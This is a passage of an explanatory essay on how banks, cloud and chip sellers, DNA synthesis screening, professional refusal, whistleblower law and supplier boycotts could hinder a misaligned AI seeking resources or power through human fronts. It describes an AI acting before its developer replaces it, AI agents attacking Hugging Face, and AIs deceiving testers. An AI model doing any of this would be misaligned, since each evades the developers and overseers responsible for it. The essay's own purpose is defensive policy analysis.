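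An AI in the United States wouldn't need smugglers to get chips, because export rules don't apply to domestic sales. Maria could order them as any other business does, if she had the money and was willing to wait. Hiding them would be harder. An H100, with its cooling and its share of the server, uses about as much electricity as an average American home. Ten thousand of them would need a building, probably a permit, and a grid connection, so the electricity company might notice more than the chip seller.

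### DNA

Companies make DNA to order for laboratories, which use it in work ranging from drug research to brewing. The AI in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* would buy from such a company. These companies have an advantage over banks because the order is a genetic sequence, which they can compare with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins before making the DNA.

In 2024, MIT researchers including Kevin Esvelt reported testing whether American DNA sellers check their customers well. With the FBI's approval, they ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people, from 38 companies, and 36 of the companies shipped them. No single piece could infect anyone, and turning such pieces into a virus takes considerable skill.

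The order came from real researchers with a good reason for it, so a company that checked the customer would have found nothing alarming. The 36 companies therefore wouldn't necessarily have supplied a terrorist. The result is still bad, because most sellers either didn't recognise the sequence or didn't think it worth stopping the order. Both failures matter if an AI has an ally in a respectable laboratory, because the customer would again look fine and a seller could detect the plan only from the sequence.

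DNA screening software also has to keep up with AI. In 2025, Microsoft researchers and colleagues reported that the software missed some dangerous proteins that AI tools had redesigned. They told the developers before publishing, and the updated software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. As far as anyone knows, no attacker had used the flaw before they found it.

Laws on screening DNA orders have been slower to develop. An American framework issued in April 2024 told researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screened both orders and customers, reported suspicious ones and kept records. It did not bind sellers directly, and buyers using private money could ignore it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. The government's AI Action Plan in July 2025 called for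 enforceable screening requirements for federally funded institutions and a way for sellers to share information about suspicious customers. In early 2026, two senators introduced a bill to require sellers to screen. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025, while Britain's 2024 guidance is voluntary.

### Where checks are worth tightening

The four markets differ in ways that affect how strict a check can reasonably be.

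| Market | Sellers | Cost of a false alarm | Does the order reveal its purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Thousands of banks and thousands of company-formation firms | High, because a business without an account can't pay its staff | Hardly, though payments reveal more over time |
| Computing power | A few very large cloud companies and many smaller ones | Low for a new customer who has to wait; high if the provider cuts off a running service | The amount and layout are visible, but the use mostly isn't |
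| Chips | One dominant designer, Nvidia, and many resellers | A delayed or lost sale, possibly worth millions | Only the quantity and the stated destination |
| DNA | Dozens; the American test covered 38 | Usually a few days' delay to an experiment | Often, if the sequence is one that scientists know to be dangerous |

False alarms matter so much because almost every customer is honest. Suppose a bank has a million business customers, one of which is a front for an AI. If a check wrongly flags just 1% of honest customers, the bank has to investigate about 10,000 of them to have a chance of finding the front. At the same error rate, a cloud company with 200 customers above some high threshold would have about two false alarms, and could send somebody to visit both.

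Stricter banking rules have other drawbacks. Ağca, Slutzky and Zeume (2026), in *The Weight of Compliance*, found that tougher American enforcement against money laundering raised costs most for small banks. In the counties most exposed to money laundering, small banks shrank and large ones grew. Overall lending there didn't fall compared with other counties, and small businesses grew. But fewer, larger banks would mean fewer separate chances to notice Maria.

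The case for tighter checks is strongest for DNA. There are relatively few sellers, a delay does little harm, and the order itself contains evidence of what the product could do. DNA also had one of the worst test results, as 95% of the sellers tested shipped the order. This suggests that DNA sellers could do much better if the law required them to check. By contrast, governments have already demanded a great deal of banks, and the purpose of a payment is still hard to see.

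Large amounts of computing power come next, because few customers buy that much and a provider can cut them off immediately. Against an AI that uses a human front, the most useful change would be for providers to ask customers what system is running on the chips and who is responsible for it, as well as where they are headquartered. A customer could lie about that too, but a false answer would give the provider a clear reason to end the contract.

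### The value of catching only some buyers

A check that Maria can pass still has some value, because the AI had to find her. Checks keep an AI from opening accounts in as many invented names as it likes. It needs a real person for each identity, and that person has to lie for it or at least keep quiet. Such people are risky to recruit, and they can change their minds. Better screening on the errand websites would have a similar effect, mostly driving an AI towards helpers who know more.

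Checks also take time. A two-week wait for a bank account could matter a lot to an AI whose developer is about to replace it, though it would hardly matter to one with years to spare. OpenAI retired GPT-4o two weeks after announcing that it would, and an AI with the same notice might not complete even one slow application.

The record that a check leaves may be more useful than the refusal. In the second Global Shell Games round, 10% of emails led to an offer of an untraceable company and 14.5% to a refusal. A refused customer could write to the next firm, so the refusals alone would not have stopped anyone. If every refusal had also produced a report that led investigators to the buyer before the next email, and each firm decided independently, the buyer's chance of getting an offer before investigators found them would have fallen from near certainty to about 41%. If only one refusal in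 ten had this effect, the chance would have been about 87%.

Following up on reports would therefore do more than stricter forms, but most of the money has gone into the forms. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion complying with financial crime rules in 2022. The 2024 federal budget gave FinCEN, which receives their reports, $229 million.

How much a record helps investigators depends on what the AI bought. If they find Maria's cloud account a year late, the provider can still shut it down, and her bank can still freeze any remaining money. Chips in a warehouse are harder to recover, though police can seize them if they know where the warehouse is. DNA may be used within weeks of the sale, so a record of the sale helps only if somebody reads it almost immediately.

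The records also go to different agencies. A bank reports to FinCEN, a chip exporter deals with the Commerce Department, and under American guidance a DNA company should contact the FBI. Maria's consultancy might look unremarkable to each agency. An investigator who could see that one small company had rented servers, bought chips and ordered DNA in the same month would have a much better reason to visit her.

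## When professionals and officials refuse

Some requests pass every formal check and still look wrong to the person handling them. That person has to decide whether to refuse, perhaps against a superior's orders and with only minutes to think. Psychologists have studied this decision in laboratories and hospitals, and a few attempted coups show how officials have made it when much more was at stake.

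### Milgram's experiments

In 1961 and 1962, the psychologist Stanley Milgram had volunteers at Yale University give what were supposed to be electric shocks to a man who was usually in another room. The volunteers thought they were helping with a study of learning. They had to give a stronger shock after each wrong answer, up to 450 volts. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. If volunteers hesitated, an experimenter in a lab coat told them to continue.

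In the first version of Milgram's obedience experiment, 26 of 40 volunteers (65%) went to the maximum of 450 volts. But Milgram ran 23 versions, with very different results. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined the 21 versions in which obeying meant going to the maximum, and found that 43.6% of the 740 volunteers did so.

Volunteers refused much more often when somebody else did. In one version, two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused to go on, and only 4 of the 40 real volunteers continued to the end. Distance from the person in charge also made refusal more common. When the experimenter left and could be reached only by telephone, 9 of 40 continued. But 37 of 40 continued when they only had to read out the questions while somebody else gave the shocks. Only 3 of 20 continued when the victim was a friend or relative.

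A person hired by an AI for an errand would be in several of these situations at once. The employer would be far away, which should make refusing easier. But the worker would probably do only an indirect part of a job that affects strangers, with no colleague who might refuse first, and these conditions should make refusing harder. Milgram never combined all of them, so we can't tell from his results which would matter most.

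In most versions of the experiment, his volunteers could also hear the man cry out, so they knew something was wrong and only had to decide what to do about it. Most of an AI's helpers would lack such a clue, because a task like handling the sale of a warehouse doesn't visibly hurt anyone.

Researchers still argue about whether the volunteers believed the shocks were real. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* describes an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata. In 18 of the 23 versions of the experiment, volunteers who fully believed they were causing pain gave weaker shocks on average than those who didn't. According to The Psychologist, Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz studied 91 interviews given straight after the experiment and found that most of these volunteers doubted anyone had been seriously harmed. Another reanalysis, which its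 researchers describe in Scientific American, concluded instead that disbelief does not explain the obedience.

Experiments with real shocks suggest that disbelief isn't the whole explanation. In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, a researcher who had tested about 800 volunteers reports that only 27 disobeyed, 21 of them out of concern for others. These volunteers may still have trusted a university not to let them do serious harm. An AI working inside a respected company could benefit from the same trust, but one hiring people anonymously through an errand website probably wouldn't.

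*Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 critique, cites evidence that Milgram kept adjusting his procedure until it produced a lot of obedience. His 65% obedience rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often people obey in general. The differences between versions of the experiment are more useful, although each version had only 20 or 40 participants.

"Obedient" only loosely describes what these people did. PsyPost's *Audio tapes reveal mass rule breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (2026) reports on a study of 136 recordings that found widespread violations of the procedure volunteers were meant to follow. Hollander had earlier identified six ways in which volunteers resisted the experimenter, and some of those who gave in had used them too, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Infamous study of humanity's 'dark side'*. Many people evidently object to an order and then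 carry it out. An AI's request would meet the same sort of reluctance, but only an actual refusal would stop it.

### A telephone order on a hospital ward

Charles Hofling's 1966 experiment is closer to what an AI could do, because the authority was only a voice on the phone. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes how a researcher calling himself Dr Smith phoned 22 nurses on night duty, none of whom had met him. He told each one to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug whose label set a daily maximum of 10, and said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived.

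Of the 22 nurses, 21 went to give the drug before an observer stopped them. The drug was actually a harmless placebo. Hospital rules forbade telephone orders, and the drug wasn't on the ward's approved list, so the nurses had several good reasons to refuse. Afterward, about half of those who complied said they hadn't noticed the dose was too high. The others had assumed a doctor's dose must be safe.

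In 1977, Rank and Jacobson ran a similar experiment with 18 nurses, and only two prepared to give the overdose. This time the caller used the name of a real doctor whom the nurses knew, the drug was Valium, and the nurses could talk to colleagues.

A familiar doctor should, if anything, have made the nurses more obedient, so the other two changes were probably more important. Nurses who knew Valium could judge the dose for themselves, and those who weren't sure could ask somebody. Asking takes time, and Dr Smith had tried to deny Hofling's nurses that time by claiming to be in a hurry. But Rank and Jacobson made all three changes at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed. With only 18 nurses, the true rate of compliance could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 35%.

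Having colleagues nearby doesn't always lead people to refuse a wrong order. In a 2020 simulation, an actor playing a senior doctor gave 48 emergency teams a wrong order about a drug, and 24 followed it. Teams whose members challenged one another poorly were more likely to follow it. Milgram's two actors made such a difference because they refused openly. A colleague who doubts an order but says nothing may even make it look more normal.

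A sense of personal responsibility also seems to help people refuse. JoVE cites a 1995 study in which nurses who refused felt more responsible than those who complied. Dr Smith's promise to sign the form later may have weakened that sense, and an employer could weaken it too by telling staff that the AI is responsible for a decision.

People are also bad at predicting whether they would refuse. Hofling's team described the telephone call to 33 other nurses and nursing students, and 31 said they wouldn't give the drug. They had nothing at stake and weren't the same people as the nurses who got the call, but the contrast is still a good reason to distrust surveys in which bankers or engineers say they would turn an AI away, and surprise drills would be better evidence.

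Hofling's result applies quite well to an AI that impersonated a superior and demanded something plainly against the rules. Hospitals have since made such orders harder to get through, with electronic prescriptions, pharmacists' checks and rules requiring staff to read instructions back. The result applies less well to an order for a normal dose of a common drug. Rank and Jacobson's nurses would have had no reason to refuse that, however much they knew and however long they discussed it.

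### Two coups that failed and one that worked

According to Gene Sharp's theory of power, a coup will fail if enough officials and workers refuse to help. One example is the German coup of 13 March 1920. A brigade of right-wing soldiers, whom the government had ordered to disband, marched into Berlin and put Wolfgang Kapp, a civil servant, in charge, and the government fled.

The Social Democrats and trade unions called a general strike, and as many as 12 million people joined. By Monday much of Berlin had no water, gas or electricity. Senior officials in the ministries wouldn't take Kapp's orders, and the central bank wouldn't pay him without an authorised signature. He gave up on 17 March, after four days.

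These officials easily recognised the coup, because Kapp had arrived with soldiers and the lawful government was still issuing statements from another city. The bank's staff didn't need a political opinion to refuse, because they had a rule about signatures. The same rule would work against an AI that had no human acting on its behalf.

The army refused too. When ministers asked the generals to defend Berlin, most declined to fire on fellow soldiers. So refusal can help a coup as well as stop one, and it would be a mistake to encourage it without a shared idea of what people should refuse.

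South Korea's officials had to decide much faster. At about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television. A military decree then banned all political activity, including parliament's. The constitution lets the president declare martial law in a war or similar emergency, but he must lift it if a majority of parliament demands this. While soldiers were entering the parliament building, 190 of the 300 members reached the chamber. They voted unanimously against martial law at about 1 a.m., and Yoon agreed to lift it before dawn.

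Some officials refused openly. Ryu Hyuk, a senior official at the justice ministry, resigned that night rather than take part. Hong Jang-won, a deputy head of the intelligence service, testified that he had received a list of politicians to arrest and had not acted on it. Yoon denied ordering arrests. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun testified that his commander had told him to bring members of parliament out of the building. Cho also testified that he told reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge. An officer in military counterintelligence testified that he had asked his unit's lawyers about seizing the election commission's computers, and that they had strongly objected.

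Many others just worked slowly. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited both the citizens who resisted and the soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. Parliament needed only about two and a half hours, so delay helped nearly as much as refusal, and an army of obedient robots would have carried out the orders without delay.

South Koreans also knew what martial law could lead to, because soldiers had killed many protesters in Gwangju in 1980 under an earlier declaration. Nobody yet has a comparable memory of an AI takeover.

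The Prussian coup of July 1932 shows how differently officials can behave when a takeover has formal legal authority. The state of Prussia had about three-fifths of Germany's population, an elected government and its own large police force. The German chancellor, Franz von Papen, used an emergency decree signed by the president to dismiss that government and take over its powers. Carl Severing, the Prussian interior minister, said he would yield only to force. He left his office that evening when Papen's new police chief arrived with two officers.

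The unions that had defeated Kapp didn't call a strike. With more than five million people unemployed, their leaders doubted that one would hold. The Prussian ministers went to court. In October the judges found the takeover partly unlawful but left Papen with most of the power, and by then he had replaced many senior officials and police chiefs. Six months after the coup, Hitler became chancellor and his ally Hermann Göring took control of the Prussian police.

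Officials who defied Kapp in 1920 were obeying the government, but defying Papen in 1932 would have meant disobeying the president. Another difference was that Papen had the army on his side, and historians still disagree about whether resistance could have succeeded. If an AI's plans reached officials as orders signed by a minister who trusted the AI, the officials would be in much the same position as Severing, and they might not know there was anything to resist.

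Strikers in Berlin in 1920 and protesters in Seoul in 2024 also had the advantage of being able to see one another. In a 1978 model, the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how one person's action can set off everyone else's. Suppose that one of ten employees would refuse an order alone, a second would refuse after seeing one refusal, a third after seeing two, and so on. All ten refuse. If the company replaces the first employee with somebody who also waits to see one refusal, all ten obey, although the other nine haven't changed. Fifty strangers running separate errands for an AI couldn't see one another refuse, so even those nearly ready to refuse might never do so.

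### What a refusal culture needs

A refusal culture is a set of shared norms in a profession or workplace under which people are expected to refuse improper requests and are protected when they do. It usually has four parts. A written duty sets out what people must refuse, so they don't have to invent a reason under pressure. They hold a licence that they could lose if they comply. Colleagues help them judge doubtful cases, and protection from dismissal makes refusing less risky.

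American professions have these parts in different proportions, and AI development has very little of the first two.

| Field | Written duty | Licence to lose | People to consult | Protection from dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | Codes put patients' safety first | Yes | Pharmacists, other clinicians, ethics committees | Varies by state |
| Law | No helping with conduct the lawyer knows is criminal or fraudulent | Yes | Other lawyers and bar associations' ethics advisers | Varies by state, and can be weak for lawyers employed by companies |
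| Engineering | Codes put public safety first | Yes for many public works, but most engineers in industry don't need one | Design reviewers | Varies by state and industry |
| AI development | Company policies and voluntary codes | No | Safety teams and sometimes outside evaluators | A California law for some safety staff; no federal law written for AI |

Doctors' refusal to take part in an execution once stopped a government from carrying it out. In February 2006, California planned to execute Michael Morales, and a judge required the state either to have anaesthetists present or to change the drugs it used. Two anaesthetists agreed to attend but withdrew hours beforehand, when they learned they might have to step in if he woke up. The American Medical Association's code forbids doctors to take part in executions. The state couldn't find another licensed professional in time for the alternative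 method. It has executed nobody since, although later lawsuits and a governor's moratorium also contributed. Other states have found doctors willing to take part.

The anaesthetists knew what the state wanted from them, but lawyers more often face a client whose purpose is unclear. The American Bar Association's model rules mainly forbid helping with what a lawyer *knows* to be a crime. In 2023, largely because of concern about money laundering, the association added a duty to look into the facts before taking on a client and while the work continues. Where states adopt it, a lawyer would have to ask what a new company was for, though a person fronting for an AI could give the same plausible answer that would satisfy a bank.

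Professionals who have a duty to refuse may not be legally protected when they do. Roger Balla, the chief lawyer at a company that sold kidney dialysis equipment in Illinois, told its president that he would do whatever was necessary to stop the sale of some defective machines. The company fired him. In 1991 the state's supreme court ruled that he couldn't sue for retaliation, partly because lawyers already had to report such dangers, so the public would be protected without giving them a right to sue. That reasoning depends on people doing their duty even when it means losing their job. Some people won't, and an AI attempting a takeover would need help only from them.

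A refusal also has little effect if someone else can give the approval instead. In January 1986 Allan McDonald, who worked for the maker of the space shuttle's booster rockets, refused to sign the recommendation to launch *Challenger* in freezing weather. His boss signed it, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after take-off, killing all seven crew members. McDonald's employer demoted him after he told investigators about the dispute, and reinstated him when members of Congress objected. A rule requiring McDonald's signature would have made his refusal much harder to bypass.

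AI developers could adopt such a rule without waiting for a licensing system. A company might require a named safety engineer to approve each new model, and prevent managers from quickly replacing an engineer who refuses with a more agreeable one. Governments could go further and license the engineers who sign. The main difficulty is that nobody has a test for misalignment as reliable as the calculations that show whether a bridge will stand. A licensing board would therefore find it hard to judge when an engineer should have refused. It could more easily punish engineers for skipping tests, hiding results or removing security controls.

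None of this would do much about requests made outside the AI company, especially requests to the unlicensed novices Jeff Kaufman expects AI to direct.

### Whistleblower law for AI workers

Employees of AI companies are probably the most likely to recognise a misaligned AI. In *AI 2027*, the company's own researchers warn the committee. But American law gives AI company employees limited protection if they warn anyone outside the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that there is no single federal whistleblower law. The main statute protecting people who report dangers to the public covers only government employees. Private-sector workers are protected mostly for reporting particular kinds of wrongdoing, and building a dangerous AI may not be illegal.

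Company contracts can add to the pressure. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*, left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, putting nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. The company backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. Few people would risk $2 million in the hope that publicity would make a company back down, so a system that relies on such people will miss most warnings.

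California's SB 53 protects a safety warning only if the risk is catastrophic, which according to Sayidali and colleagues means more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments also limited coverage mainly to staff whose job is to deal with the most serious safety risks. An engineer elsewhere in the company who noticed an AI renting servers for itself might not be protected.

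The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) has supporters from both parties. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and double their lost pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. The bill went to a committee in May 2025 and was still there in June 2026. That month, two of its sponsors proposed amending the annual defence bill to add nearly identical protections, which would also cover contractors.

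"Substantial and specific" is a sensible standard for a worker who has seen an AI copy itself or deceive its testers. It would be harder to meet for someone with only a vague suspicion about a routine request, which may be all that most people ever have. The proposals are also mainly about reporting. Someone whose manager is an AI, like the staff of Andon Market, might want to refuse an instruction without accusing anyone, and the employer could treat the refusal as ordinary disobedience.

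### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had asked to examine it.

OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. The company called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but didn't publish the details.

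The researchers deny wrongdoing. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Korbak says the company told him, only verbally, that it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang says she heard that she was fired for accessing an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and hadn't removed it when she asked. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and the researchers' joint letter says he removed sensitive details from what he shared. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

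According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research. They could have been hiding a breach of the rules or talking privately with a colleague in the same field. The researchers say they never gave outsiders any confidential information.

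The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. An AI company has good reasons to guard its secrets, such as preventing theft of its models, and safety staff can break rules like anyone else. But most other employees don't know exactly what the company objected to. If they can't tell which conversations are safe, they may stop having useful ones, even if all three dismissals were fair. The researchers say this is already happening. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell evaluators and letting someone independent review dismissals of safety staff.

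Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI on 29 October, asking it to promise not to fire people who share safety information. Their letter cites a *New York Times* report that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. On the day of the letter, OpenAI said that when it replayed the attack, its new monitors flagged it more than 30 hours in advance. If the reports are accurate, the two employees recognised a real problem that the company could have fixed, but they had no power to stop the tests.

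The proposed federal law might not have helped Korbak even if his account is correct. According to LegisLetter's summary, the law would protect warnings to Congress, the Justice Department or a worker's own boss, and METR is none of these. Yet a researcher with a half-formed suspicion about an AI may go first to an outside evaluator, because its staff could look at the evidence and say whether it was worth reporting, an option Hofling's nurses did not have.

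## Whether one refusal matters when others can supply

A buyer who is refused can ask another seller. Suppose 38 companies sell something dangerous, the same number as in the American DNA test, and each independently refuses 95% of the time. A buyer who tries them all still has about an 86% chance of success (1 − 0.95^38). In the actual test, 95% of the companies shipped the order, so even reversing that result wouldn't be enough. To bring the buyer's chance down to 5%, each company would have to refuse about 99.9% of the time.

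Sellers can make the buyer much less likely to succeed by warning one another. Suppose the buyer tries one company at a time, and an alert from any company makes all the others refuse. If every refusal leads to an alert, the buyer gets only one attempt, with a 5% chance of success. If only one refusal in ten leads to an alert, the chance is about 34%. That is still lower than the 54% chance the buyer would have if each company became stricter and refused 98% of the time, but never shared alerts.

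A buyer who contacted all 38 companies on the same day might have the product before any alert arrived, in which case the buyer's chance of success would return to 86%. But if every company waited a few days before shipping, contacting them all at once would hurt the buyer's chances. About 36 companies would refuse, and even if each refusal had only a one-in-ten chance of causing an alert, the buyer would succeed about 2% of the time.

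Alerts help only if other sellers can recognise the same buyer or order, which is easier for DNA than for server time. A false alert could also cut an honest laboratory off from every supplier at once, so a shared system would need a quick way to appeal.

### What people could demand from an AI

Suppliers can also bargain over their help. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models what people could get from an AI that needs them but doesn't care about them. In biology, mutualism is a relationship that benefits both sides.

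In the model, people and the AI divide a fixed stock of resources. Four quantities decide whether they can reach a deal that leaves people at least as well off as before AI:

- θ (theta) is the AI's independence from people, meaning the fraction of its full productivity that it keeps without their help. At 0 it can do nothing alone, and at 1 it doesn't need anyone.
- x_h is the share of resources that people need to be as well off as they were before AI.
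- x̄ is the share that keeps human labour, institutions and infrastructure going. If people get less than this, the AI loses their help.
- γ (gamma) is the cost that people can impose on the AI if bargaining fails, as a fraction of its full output.

The value of x_h depends on how productive AI makes people. Mohseni measures people's well-being as 1 − e^(−sx), where x is their share of resources and s is their productivity. Before AI, people had all the resources (x = 1) and s was 1, so x_h is 1/s. If AI makes people four times as productive, they need only a quarter of the resources to be as well off as before, so x_h is 0.25.

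Suppose also that x̄ is 0.1. An AI that gives people a share x and keeps their help produces 1 − x, while an AI that works alone produces θ, so it will give up at most 1 − θ. If θ is 0.6, the AI could give people 30% of the resources and produce 0.7 instead of 0.6, so both sides would gain. Once θ reaches 0.75, the AI would give people at most what they need, and exchange alone can't protect them.

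At θ = 0.8, the AI would give up at most 0.20, which is 0.05 too little. People could still get their 0.25 if they could impose a loss γ of more than 0.05 on the AI, because a breakdown would then leave it with less than 0.75. If the AI didn't need people at all, γ would have to be above 0.25.

The AI's capability doesn't affect the 0.75 limit, because a more capable AI produces more both with people and without them. But it does affect γ, because damage equal to a tenth of an AI's output today would equal only a thousandth of it once that output had grown a hundredfold.

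Below the limit, people can still get a bad deal. An AI with enough bargaining power would give people only enough to keep them working. In this example, that is a tenth of the resources, which would leave them with about half their earlier well-being. This assumes a breakdown would leave them with even less. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of values. Exchange could have kept people as well off as before in 62% of them, but it did so in only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they aren't forecasts.

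Rival AIs might compete for human help, which would raise people's share, but never above 1 − θ. The economics writer Noah Smith sees another reason for hope in the limited amount of AI, which may let people keep well-paid jobs even if AI is better at everything. Mohseni replies that this only keeps θ below 1, but in the example θ has to be below 0.75.

### Suppliers who can replace one another

These calculations treat people as a single party. Mohseni's Proposition 8 divides them into identical groups, any of which could supply what the AI needs. For example, two mining towns might each be able to provide all of an AI's copper. If one asks for a generous share of resources, the other can ask for slightly less and get the whole order. They keep undercutting each other until each gets only what it would have had without a deal.

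This happens even if the AI can't function without copper. Neither town has leverage on its own, because if one refuses to sell, the AI can buy from the other. If they negotiated together, they would have a chokepoint, which is an input that has no substitute and is controlled by one supplier or by a group acting together.

Mohseni assumes that more capable AIs will be more independent, bargain harder and be harder to hurt. The model also leaves out hidden buyers. It measures only how well off people are, so it would miss a takeover that left them comfortable.

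In Proposition 8, suppliers are especially easy to replace because either town can fill the whole order, the AI can switch immediately and for free, and neither town refuses on principle. If the AI needed copper from both towns, each would have leverage on its own. Real buyers also need time to switch, and three refusals give a rough idea of how long.

### Drugs for executions

American states that execute prisoners began losing their drug suppliers around 2011, a shortage that *Governing* traces to boycotts in Europe. Hospira, an American company, announced its own exit in 2011, according to Tayag's *Death Penalty Drugs Teach Us About Scientific Progress and the Free Market*.

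States switched to other drugs, and then to compounding pharmacies, which mix medicines to order. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Lethal Injection*, South Dakota executed a man with a compounded drug in October 2012, less than two years after Hospira's announcement.

The replacement execution drugs were worse than the old ones. The Marshall Project (2016) reported that compounded pentobarbital lost its strength faster than the factory-made version, and that three states were in court over their drug sources. States also tried untested doses, and four executions in 2014 went wrong, according to WNYC's *Botched Lethal Injection Executions Reignite Death Penalty Debate* (2015). The United States executed 35 people in 2014, the fewest in two decades. Refusals to supply drugs weren't the only reason for the low number of executions in those years, since court rulings also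 stopped some.

Companies that refused to supply execution drugs found it hard to make their refusals effective. Texas refused to return drugs to two pharmacies, according to IPS's *Texas, Pharmacies Clash over Execution Drugs* (2013). When Pfizer banned sales for executions, Texas expected no effect, Scientific American's *Pfizer Ban on Lethal Drug Sales Complicates Executions in 20 States* reports. Georgia made the names of its supplying pharmacies a state secret, according to the ABA Journal's *States keep mum on where lethal injection drugs are made*. Secrecy protected the new suppliers from the public pressure that large drug companies faced.

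By 2025 the United States was executing more than 40 people a year again, and Alabama had begun using nitrogen gas, which made the drug companies' refusals to supply drugs irrelevant there. The refusals caused years of delay and expense but did not end executions.

### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven is a US military programme that uses AI to analyse drone footage and other intelligence. After employees protested in 2018, Google decided not to renew its contract for the project. The contract was worth $9 million, but The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

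The military barely had to wait for a replacement. Kraus (2026) says in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* that it kept using Google's algorithms after the contract ended in 2019, with another company maintaining them. Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work, but this second withdrawal didn't end the project either. Palantir, a data analysis company, was reportedly working on Maven by December 2019 (The Next Web, 2019), and Microsoft and Amazon also took on some of the work.

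One member of the Maven team believes Google's resistance did cause a delay, and blames it for a mistaken American drone strike that killed ten Afghan civilians in 2021. If that is right, the refusal mattered more than the quick replacement suggests, though not in a way the protesters wanted. But nobody can check whether better software would have prevented the strike.

Palantir's contract ceiling for Maven passed $1 billion in May 2025, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Google has dropped its 2018 promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, and has agreed to supply the military's classified networks. Meanwhile, the Pentagon certified Palantir as the only possible supplier of Maven's main software, according to the title of Poulson's *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*. Palantir, which had not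 refused, therefore held something close to a chokepoint even though several companies were willing to supply the military.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic should have been much harder to replace. Its model, Claude, was the first leading AI model on the military's classified networks, and Maven's software relied on it. The Pentagon also had contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*), but it hadn't built their models into the same systems.

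In early 2026, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The talks collapsed in late February, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours, according to Hvylya, which cites The Atlantic.

Installing the replacements took much longer. According to Emil Michael, a senior official, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models by 10 September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). It stopped using Claude in early October, about seven months after the talks failed. This was later than planned because Claude was part of so many systems (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). But the Pentagon kept using Claude while it switched, so the refusal never left it without AI.

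After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk, which the company says has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In August a judge ruled that the government could stop buying Claude but couldn't punish Anthropic for refusing, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*. A month later an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. It is therefore still uncertain how far American law protects a supplier that refuses the government.

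Michael now says it was a mistake to rely on one model, no matter which company made it. A supplier may be able to use a chokepoint only once, because the buyer will then make sure it has alternatives.

All three buyers were governments with plenty of money and legal authority. An AI posing as a company couldn't blacklist a supplier, and might struggle to pay for a seven-month transition. But the drug makers, Google and Anthropic could object because they knew what their customers wanted, and a company selling to a disguised AI wouldn't know that.

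### Dividing people by offering some of them gains

Before Anthropic's deadline, employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies to refuse the same demands. They called their letter "We Will Not Be Divided", according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. "They’re trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in," the employees wrote, as quoted in *Employees at Google and OpenAI support Anthropic’s Pentagon stand in open letter*.

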